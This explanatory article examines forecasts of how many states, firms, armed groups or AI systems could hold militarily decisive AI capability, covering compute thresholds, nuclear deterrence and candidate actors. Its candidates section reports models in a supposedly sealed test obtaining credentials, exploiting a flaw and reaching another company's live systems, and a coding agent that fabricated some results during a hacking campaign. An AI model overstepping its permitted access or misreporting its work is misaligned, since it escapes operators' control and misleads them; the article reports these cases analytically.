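# Forecasts of how many actors will hold militarily decisive AI capability

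## The question and the terms it uses

Forecasts of how many actors will hold militarily decisive AI capability estimate how many governments, companies, armed groups and AI systems will be able to use AI to defeat a major military power or cause destruction on that scale. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a spring 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. In it, 46 percent of experts expected two or three actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI models in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens. The survey asked about the number of actors able to build these models, which can be much higher or lower than the number able to win a war with AI, because an actor may build a model but have no army, or use a model that somebody else built.

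The number of holders matters because each proposed policy would work only for some numbers. Two governments can bargain directly, as Washington and Moscow did over missiles. Forty holders make 780 pairs, and a treaty among them would need inspectors and some way of dealing with those who stay out. Governments would also have to spend more on surviving an attack, since they could hardly expect to deter every holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers national rules for developers, two bodies modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and a joint project led by the United States with its allies. The joint project is meant to reduce the number of holders. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to it first, perhaps one day only to it, and the number of leading projects would fall "from perhaps four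 projects to perhaps one". The project would also add bureaucracy and concentrate power.

The number of actors also affects which countries gain an advantage. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States leads. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

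### How a model is trained and run

The AI in question is mostly large general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft on national AI programmes that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that one recent Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights.

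Developers start with random values for these numbers and then train the model. A computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage, called pre-training, uses a large part of the public internet. Post-training then uses a smaller amount of more expensive material, such as programming tasks with tests attached, and reinforces behaviour that passes the tests.

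Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). For scale, the American rule of January 2025 that first put model weights under export control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration rescinded it four months later. Performance has tended to rise predictably with model size, data and compute, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. But the way developers divide their compute has changed fast. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67 percent to 7. A count of potential developers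 based on who can afford one giant pre-training run therefore now considers only a small part of what the leaders spend.

Inference is running a finished model, and inference compute is the computing power it uses. Running a model requires its weights and enough chips to hold them, and the compute needed grows with use because each extra copy working on a task needs its own share of the hardware. If each weight takes half a byte, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so holding the weights alone would take five chips.

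OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone may download, run and modify these open-weight models, and no government order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date, so it changes over time. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire that produced the 46 and 54 percent figures, asked about the frontier as it would stand in 2035. Someone could consistently expect two builders at that frontier and dozens of states with models as good as the best of 2026.

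Lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and a follower's model matching it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. In a war, the in-house date is probably the one that matters, since a government could ask for an unreleased model.

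### Four conditions for counting an actor

An actor is a state, firm, group or AI system that decides for itself how to use its capability. Militarily decisive capability is AI capability that lets its holder defeat a major military power or cause comparable destruction. States matter mostly because they could meet the first condition, and armed groups almost entirely because they could meet the second. This is a lower bar than decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Only one actor at a time can have such a lead, but several can hold militarily decisive capability at once, as several states hold nuclear arsenals.

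To hold militarily decisive AI capability, an actor needs a capable enough model, access to that model, the means to field it, and independence in deciding how and against whom to use it. Nobody has publicly shown that any 2026 model is capable enough, so anyone applying these conditions to real cases has to use the 2026 frontier models as stand-ins.

A middle power with good armed forces and a few large data centres could download Kimi K3 and run it at home without permission, but it would have less capability in a cyber conflict than a government on the list for unrestricted versions of the best closed models. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most severe outcome,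 while the best closed models did so for an average of twenty flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the full advantage of those models, but a government with the unrestricted versions would.

An actor can lack access to a model even when it has everything else it needs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised of the two, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. A European defence ministry that was not one of those partners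 cannot run the model, even if it has the engineers, computers and weapons and its parliament places no restrictions on it.

Fielding means turning access into military effect, which takes computing power, weapons, people and organisation. A militia that had stolen a model's weights but had no data centre would be an extreme example of failing to do this. There is a milder failure in the US military, the best-funded in the world. The Department of Defense uses several companies' frontier models, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who does in 20 minutes at home, on a private Claude subscription, what takes four hours on government systems. The department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, does not let this official build agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long task by itself. This is one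 anonymous person's account of desk work, and the classified systems are further along, but it suggests that fielding is a matter of degree and that a purchase contract is weak evidence of it.

The June order also shows why independence matters. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Until then, these users had a frontier model, could run it and had built it into their work, but they had no control over whether they could keep using it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. By their account, some businesses had to stop mid-task, and an ally whose targeting or cyber defence ran on those models would have been in the same position.

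Under a strict definition of independence, no state would qualify, since even the United States and China rely on foreign lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. An alternative is to treat independence as a fraction. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring both the computing power a state can use to field AI agents and the fraction of its national AI power that comes from sources it controls. The measures are theoretical and nobody has yet calculated them for real countries, but they separate two quantities that most rankings of AI powers add together.

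### The candidates

Everyone counts the United States as an actor. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. But companies own the models, and it is hard to decide whether to count Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as actors alongside their government. Segal thinks they are geopolitical actors in their own right, able to cut weaker states off from models during a dispute. They have also set terms for the US government. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defence contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. But these firms have no troops, and the June order closed a product line in days.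 They easily meet the tests of capability and access, but they fail the test of fielding unless the AI does the fighting itself, as it might in a cyber attack. They also stay independent only as long as their government allows it.

China's AI developers are large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Who decides is clearer there. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party does, through a long-standing policy of moving civilian technology to the armed forces. China's capability is in more doubt, because the top American labs have roughly sixteen times the computing power of the Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited by ChinaTalk.

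Every candidate other than the two producers depends on a supplier, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that none of them is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about 148 billion dollars into AI since early 2024, but it depends on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return. The other candidates mentioned most often are the European Union, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Forecasters who expect dozens of holders must assume that many such states will overcome their dependence on suppliers, or that this dependence matters less than Woodward and Rogoyski think.

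Armed groups can rent a capable model or download one. The best-documented precedent is a state operation. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check its results by hand because it fabricated some of them. The tools were mostly open-source, so a group without state backing could copy the method. Ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022, well before such tools existed, but that harm was far smaller than the defeat of a major power.

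The last candidate is an AI system acting against its operators. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was a sealed test environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the headline that the models had gone rogue. They think the models followed an instruction to find paths through a computer system, and that the people in charge had failed to enforce any limits. That seems a fair reading of who was at fault, but it does less to settle how to count actors, since a system that reaches its goal by routes its operator would never have approved is already outside the operator's control in one respect.

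### Where things stood in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index with 65 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware. The firm had just changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores, so the gap is not comparable with earlier ones. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs get better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody has yet measured a gap of that size.

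The year's main test of who decides took place inside the United States. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A California court threw out one of the two designations in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to the summary in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18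 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other American suppliers, without waiting for the courts. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The switch took about half a year in a country with several frontier developers.

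## What makes an AI capability militarily decisive

Whether a model counts as militarily decisive depends on what its holder must be able to do with it. The highest bar is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". He was describing an AI project far enough ahead of the others to set up a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

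Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds Bostrom's definition of the term too vague to apply to particular weapons. He says an actor has the advantage if it could, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. Bostrom's definition leaves out willingness. Including it means the same weapon could give the advantage to one actor but not another. For example, a pathogen that killed nearly everyone might suit a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. What counts as decisive also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now.

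### Defeat, disarmament and destruction

Short of world domination, AI could help an actor defeat a major power in war, remove a major power's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or cause mass destruction without winning a war. Writers on AI call all of these capabilities decisive, but the list of actors who would hold each one is different.

Defeating a major power's forces takes an army, navy or air force that has absorbed AI better than its opponent's has. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes this as a systemic shift, in which AI changes the balance between hiding and finding or between precision and mass. Middle powers with good armed forces and reliable access to a strong model could have this capability, though mostly against opponents without nuclear weapons.

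In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even swarms of AI-run drones would not make it safe to invade a state whose nuclear weapons could destroy some of the invader's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, an actor that wants to defeat the United States, Russia or China outright has to disarm it first.

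Very few actors could attempt a disarming strike. The United States is the obvious candidate and China is a possible one, but whether they have the capability also depends on the target. The United States might be able to disarm North Korea, which has a small arsenal, but it would not come close to disarming Russia.

Nine states can already cause mass destruction with nuclear weapons, so AI matters here by giving that ability to actors without them. These actors need no army, and some would not care about retaliation. Fearon thinks this spread of destructive power to individuals and small groups, especially through biological and chemical weapons, is likely to be the most worrying effect of advanced AI on national security. Mitre also worries about a "malicious mentor" that coaches nonexperts, but he adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.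 A forecast of dozens of holders is reasonable for this kind of capability but would be very strange for the ability to disarm a nuclear power.

### The argument from faster weapons research

The usual argument for a decisive AI lead is about defeating or disarming a major power. It has four premises:

1. AI speeds up weapons research.
2. The actor with the best AI gets far ahead in weapons as a result.
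3. It can field the new weapons before its rivals adapt.
4. The new weapons defeat the deterrents that protect those rivals, above all nuclear retaliation.

Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the conclusion at 24 percent.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, is a survey of expert statements presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It describes three doctrines, which imply different numbers of actors with militarily decisive AI. In the dominance doctrine, AI lets one country overpower the rest, so there should eventually be one holder. In the extinction doctrine, humans lose control of superintelligent AI, so there would be no human holder. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without letting any country overpower the rest, so the number of holders should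 roughly follow ordinary military strength. The survey doesn't measure how common each view is, and many of the experts hedge between doctrines.

AI could be militarily decisive by speeding up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, uses submarines as an example. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. On its first deployment, the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would face sensors fifty years more advanced than those planners expected at the end of its service life.

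The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by extracting good predictions from wrong theories. Weapons research also needs physical experiments, which take time and materials. AI has done best on narrow, well-defined problems such as protein folding, and Fearon notes that solving one of these can lead almost immediately to a drug or a vaccine. A new weapon system needs much more work after the design problem is solved.

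A decisive capability needs to give a lasting lead, but rivals may speed up too. The dominance doctrine holds that automated AI research will make a lead last, because once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. Pimpale thinks this argument was more persuasive when Bostrom was writing, because people could then imagine a program going from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Large language models need long training runs, so he expects the same progress to take months or years, with several projects advancing at the same time.

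As a rough calculation, suppose AI makes weapons research ten times faster, and a follower gets the same AI seven months after the leader, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the average Chinese lag. In those seven months, the leader does research that would have taken 70 months at the old speed, while the follower does seven months' worth. That puts the leader a little over five years ahead. But the follower now works ten times faster too, and can do the same research in just over six months. The leader therefore has about half a year to turn five years of progress into working weapons. If the speed-up keeps growing, as the dominance doctrine holds, the lead is larger.

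Small leads could also matter more where capability increases in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning depth. Some military moves, such as reorganising supply lines, look attractive for the first several steps and turn out badly only later. A side whose AI can plan just past that point can set traps that the other side's AI cannot detect.

**Fielding in time.** Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb it to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Mitre draws the same lesson from the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology has mattered more than reaching the breakthrough first. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, which have their own limits, and thousands of decisions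 by people who disagree and keep information to themselves.

Some gains need little new hardware, however, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed with 80,000 Hours. A state that suddenly got much better at processing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects might gain a lot, and its rivals might not notice. Rivals would notice a missile shield or a network of sensors across the ocean, and would have years to respond. So the state leading in AI is most likely to surprise its rivals with software, but most of what it would need to disarm a nuclear power is large and visible.

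### Whether AI can remove nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence between major powers rests on mutual assured destruction, in which each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who have written about the future of deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, see three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it launches.

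Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to help find them. Navies could respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keeping their boats close to home. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat would probably gain none of what it hoped for.

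AI looks more useful against the missile trucks that Russia and China move around their territory. Pattern recognition could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb, and the United States probably already collects more images than its analysts can examine. But Russia and China can cover roads with netting, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Command networks are the most uncertain case, because AI is already changing cyber operations and outsiders know little about command systems. States have protected these systems with separate networks and with bunkers about 700 metres underground. Britain also puts a sealed letter from the prime minister on each missile submarine. The letter may order the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, so an attacker who cut every link to London might still face a nuclear response.

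According to Winter-Levy, Washington is discussing a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Fearon points out that even against a perfect shield, a nuclear state could still smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities in advance.

A disarming strike has to destroy its targets nearly every time. If an attacker destroys each of an opponent's 300 missiles with 99 percent probability, three survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 99.98 percent per missile. At the 99 percent rate, a shield that stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles raises the chance that nothing gets through from 5 to 74 percent, but most leaders would find a one-in-four chance of losing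 a city hard to accept. These figures treat each missile's survival as independent. In a real attack, one wrong assumption could spare dozens at once, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target to find out.

Pimpale (2026) makes the best opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford radar satellites that pick up submarines' wakes, laser satellites that detect submarines down to about 200 metres, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo on using them.

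Pimpale's figures do not quite support his conclusion. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, and making and launching rockets accounts for the rest. If AI cut research and administration costs to nothing, total spending would fall to between a third and a half of its original level. A tenfold cut would also require the remaining costs to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale expects much of that reduction, because specialised parts can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But in his illustration of missile defence, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold cut would only make their costs equal. An interceptor costing $100,000, far less than the missile, would require a hundredfold cut.

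Edward Geist of RAND doubts that money is the main obstacle. In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that missing information and complexity make it impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights his idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI that makes an enemy's picture of the battlefield unreliable. If they worked, defenders could use AI to hide their forces as effectively as attackers could use it to find them.

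The value of a nearly perfect strike is a political question. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal gains nothing, because the remaining 10 percent could still do catastrophic damage. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, a state could gain bargaining power even if its strike would fall well short of disarming its opponent completely, and more actors would count as holding militarily decisive AI capability.

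On current evidence, AI is unlikely to let anyone reliably disarm Russia or China in the next decade, though small arsenals are more exposed. This could be wrong mainly if AI advances so fast that defenders have no time for countermeasures, a case Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to take seriously. AI could also affect deterrence without disarming anyone. Horowitz (2026) argues that the less nuclear states trust their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

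### Cyber operations, autonomous weapons and faster research

Pimpale asks three questions about any proposed route to dominance: who could use it, what materials it needs, and how long the user would have to control the AI. These questions apply equally well to lesser kinds of decisive capability.

Cyber operations need the fewest resources. A computer and access to a capable model could be enough, so firms, armed groups and AI systems are all candidates. Segal lists cyberattacks among the things AI companies could do by themselves if they reached superintelligence. An ordinary intrusion may be quick, but an attack on a well-protected military network needs long hidden access, and the defender may discover it or fix the vulnerability at any moment. Threats are also of limited use, because a target that learns of a weakness can repair it. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations against a nuclear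 state would mainly gain time for other attacks. Cyber operations add many candidates for causing mass destruction but, alone, hardly any for defeating a major power.

Autonomous weapons need components, factories, energy and people to maintain them, so in practice the actors able to build them are states. Building an arsenal large enough to matter against a major power would probably take years. But a state can reveal these weapons without losing their value, so it can use them to threaten as well as to fight. Pimpale also considers an AI company that secretly builds a drone swarm to use against its own government, though the company would have to hide the production as well as the drones.

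Of the three routes, faster research takes the most computing power. It also needs laboratories and test ranges, and its users are the companies and governments with the best models. An actor has to keep control of the model for a long time, because an employee who seized one for an afternoon might get designs but would still need somebody to build and test them. A government that kept its lead for ten years could use the research to improve every other weapon it has, and only this route might one day let it disarm a major nuclear power. This route may also be the hardest to observe. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. If so, rivals might not know which few actors had the capability until the weapons appeared.

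## Fixed thresholds and thresholds that move with the frontier

Suppose six actors are developing AI. One leads, and the others reach each new level of capability 2, 6, 12, 18 and 30 months later. One forecaster could treat a fixed level as militarily decisive and count every actor that has reached it. That count is one when the leader gets there, four after 12 months and six after 30. Another forecaster could count every actor within six months of the frontier, and would get three on that first day and at every later date. The two could agree on every fact about the six actors and still publish forecasts of six and three holders.

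An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, like the one in the first forecast, while a relative threshold is defined by distance from the frontier or from a rival. The number of actors above an absolute threshold can hardly fall, so forecasters can disagree only about how fast it rises. With a relative threshold, the number rises only if followers close the gap.

Epoch AI's database of models uses both kinds of threshold. It labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, so ten models qualify at any date. It labels a model "large-scale" if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. By Epoch AI's count, only two models had passed that threshold in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023. CFR's question about the frontier of 2035 used a threshold that moves with the frontier, so the experts who answered "dozens"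 were predicting that many followers would catch up.

### A forecast that uses both thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast both kinds of count from the same data. Governments had started to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the American rule of January 2025 used 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds by the end of 2028.

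The forecast is fitted to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, drawn from Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model makes that list if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, the best at some task or historically important. The data exclude 2024 because that year's list was still incomplete. The forecast assumes that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1 times a year, an average of the historical rate of 6.3 and a separate forecast of 3.4, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. It allocates 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

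Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Historically, each band of models ten times larger than the last had received roughly ten times as much compute in total. They therefore assigned about 90 percent of the compute to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9 percent to the band below. They then ran a simulation 1,000 times, drawing models from each band until the compute ran out, and reported the middle 90 percent of the results.

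The simulation also depends on the size of the largest model, which Kumar and Manning set with a parameter called the largest model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest run. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is 50 percent, and at most twenty if it is 5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46 percent in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15 percent in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5 and 50 percent and made low values more likely than they had been in the past, because newcomers such as xAI and Mistral had joined the leaders.

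The number of models forecast for the end of 2028 depends heavily on the threshold. The median is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (range 103 to 306), 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), 27 above 10^27, and three above 10^28. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of about 6 to 35.

That steadiness comes mostly from an assumption about the largest training run's share of total compute. Kumar and Manning draw this share from the same distribution in each of the four years, so the median could hardly have moved. In their example, total training compute is 10^30 FLOP, of which 9 × 10^29 goes to the top band. If the largest run takes half of the total, a typical model in the top band uses about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, so there is enough compute for five. If the largest run takes 5 percent,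 a typical model uses a tenth as much and there is enough for 56. Doubling the total compute would also double what a typical model uses, so the number of models would stay the same. The count in this example is roughly 2.8 divided by the largest run's share. The forecast therefore assumes how crowded the top will be, which is the main thing a forecaster of actors wants to find out.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) varies this input. In 2030, its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios have three, 11 and 56 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP. The relative threshold gives a steadier count, but a less certain one in these scenarios, since its highest value is 19 times its lowest, compared with about nine times for the absolute threshold. The aggressive scenario would need around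 700 gigawatts for training alone, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

The historical record shows the pattern of the six actors. Kumar and Manning count 2 notable models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2020, 9 by the end of 2021, 29 by the end of 2022 and 54 by the end of 2023. Over the same years, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11. All of these counts fall within their method's 90 percent intervals, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years, so this was not a hard test.

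### Models, developers and states

These forecasts count models, and one actor can release many. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers based in four countries: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. At the same ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers, but if the large companies each release more models, the number of developers could stay at 12.

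In mid-2025, the forecast for 10^25 FLOP was on track. Kumar and Manning expected between 32 and 64 models above that threshold by the end of the year, and Epoch AI had found 33, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks less accurate. Kumar and Manning expected three to eleven models by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has xAI's Grok-3 and, on an estimate it labels speculative, Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP.

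Nobody outside the companies knows how far the real figure falls below 24. Developers disclose less than they used to, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, only slightly above the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Grok-3 used in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in growth to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and expects it to be temporary.

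During a pause like this, the two thresholds behave alike. If the largest run stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it stays at 5 × 10^25, and the number of models above it grows just as it would under an absolute threshold. Meanwhile, models have kept improving, largely through post-training, so the difference in FLOP between two models has become a poor guide to the difference in their capability. Absolute compute thresholds have a related problem. Because algorithms improve, a fixed number of FLOP produces a better model every year, and an actor that never trains above 10^26 FLOP may still reach the capability that took 10^26 in 2025.

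European regulators face this problem in practice. France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission can do without new legislation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

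### Why capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how both counts can be right. They treat a model's performance as depending on how much its developer spends on training compute and on how much performance each dollar buys, which they call compute efficiency. Compute efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer calculations. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, including for the biggest spenders (the performance effect).

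In one illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some capability X. The large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches X, the large investor is well beyond it.

Suppose the six actors differ only in their budgets and efficiency improves fourfold a year. An actor that spends about four fifths as much as the leader is then two months behind. The lag is six months at half the leader's budget, 12 at a quarter, 18 at an eighth and 30 at a thirty-second. If the budgets stay the same, all six eventually pass any fixed level, but the five behind the leader get no closer to it.

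Budgets change, and Pilz and colleagues go on to relax their assumptions. Large companies have raised their spending faster than anyone else. This lowers the relative count by moving the frontier away from followers, but it does not change the absolute count, because followers still reach any fixed level on the same date. Keeping better algorithms secret can hold down both counts, because followers do not get the efficiency gains. Publishing a model's weights, or having them stolen, has the opposite effect.

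The gap can also close because further improvement stops mattering. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program is worth very little, and anyone can catch up. Some military tasks may be similar. Spotting a tank in a clear satellite photograph probably has a ceiling, after which the leader gains nothing from a better model. It is harder to see a ceiling for planning against an opponent who is also planning.

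### Which threshold fits which danger

Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring very large gains where one side's success is the other's failure, as in high-speed trading or a court case. A war between armed forces that both use AI is the same kind of contest, so the capability to defeat a major power needs a relative threshold. That threshold should measure distance from the opponent, since an actor 18 months behind the frontier might overwhelm a neighbour 30 months behind but lose to the leader. The United States and China are both close to the frontier, so for anyone who wants to defeat one of them, distance from the opponent is nearly the same as distance from the frontier, at least in the parts of a war that AI decides.

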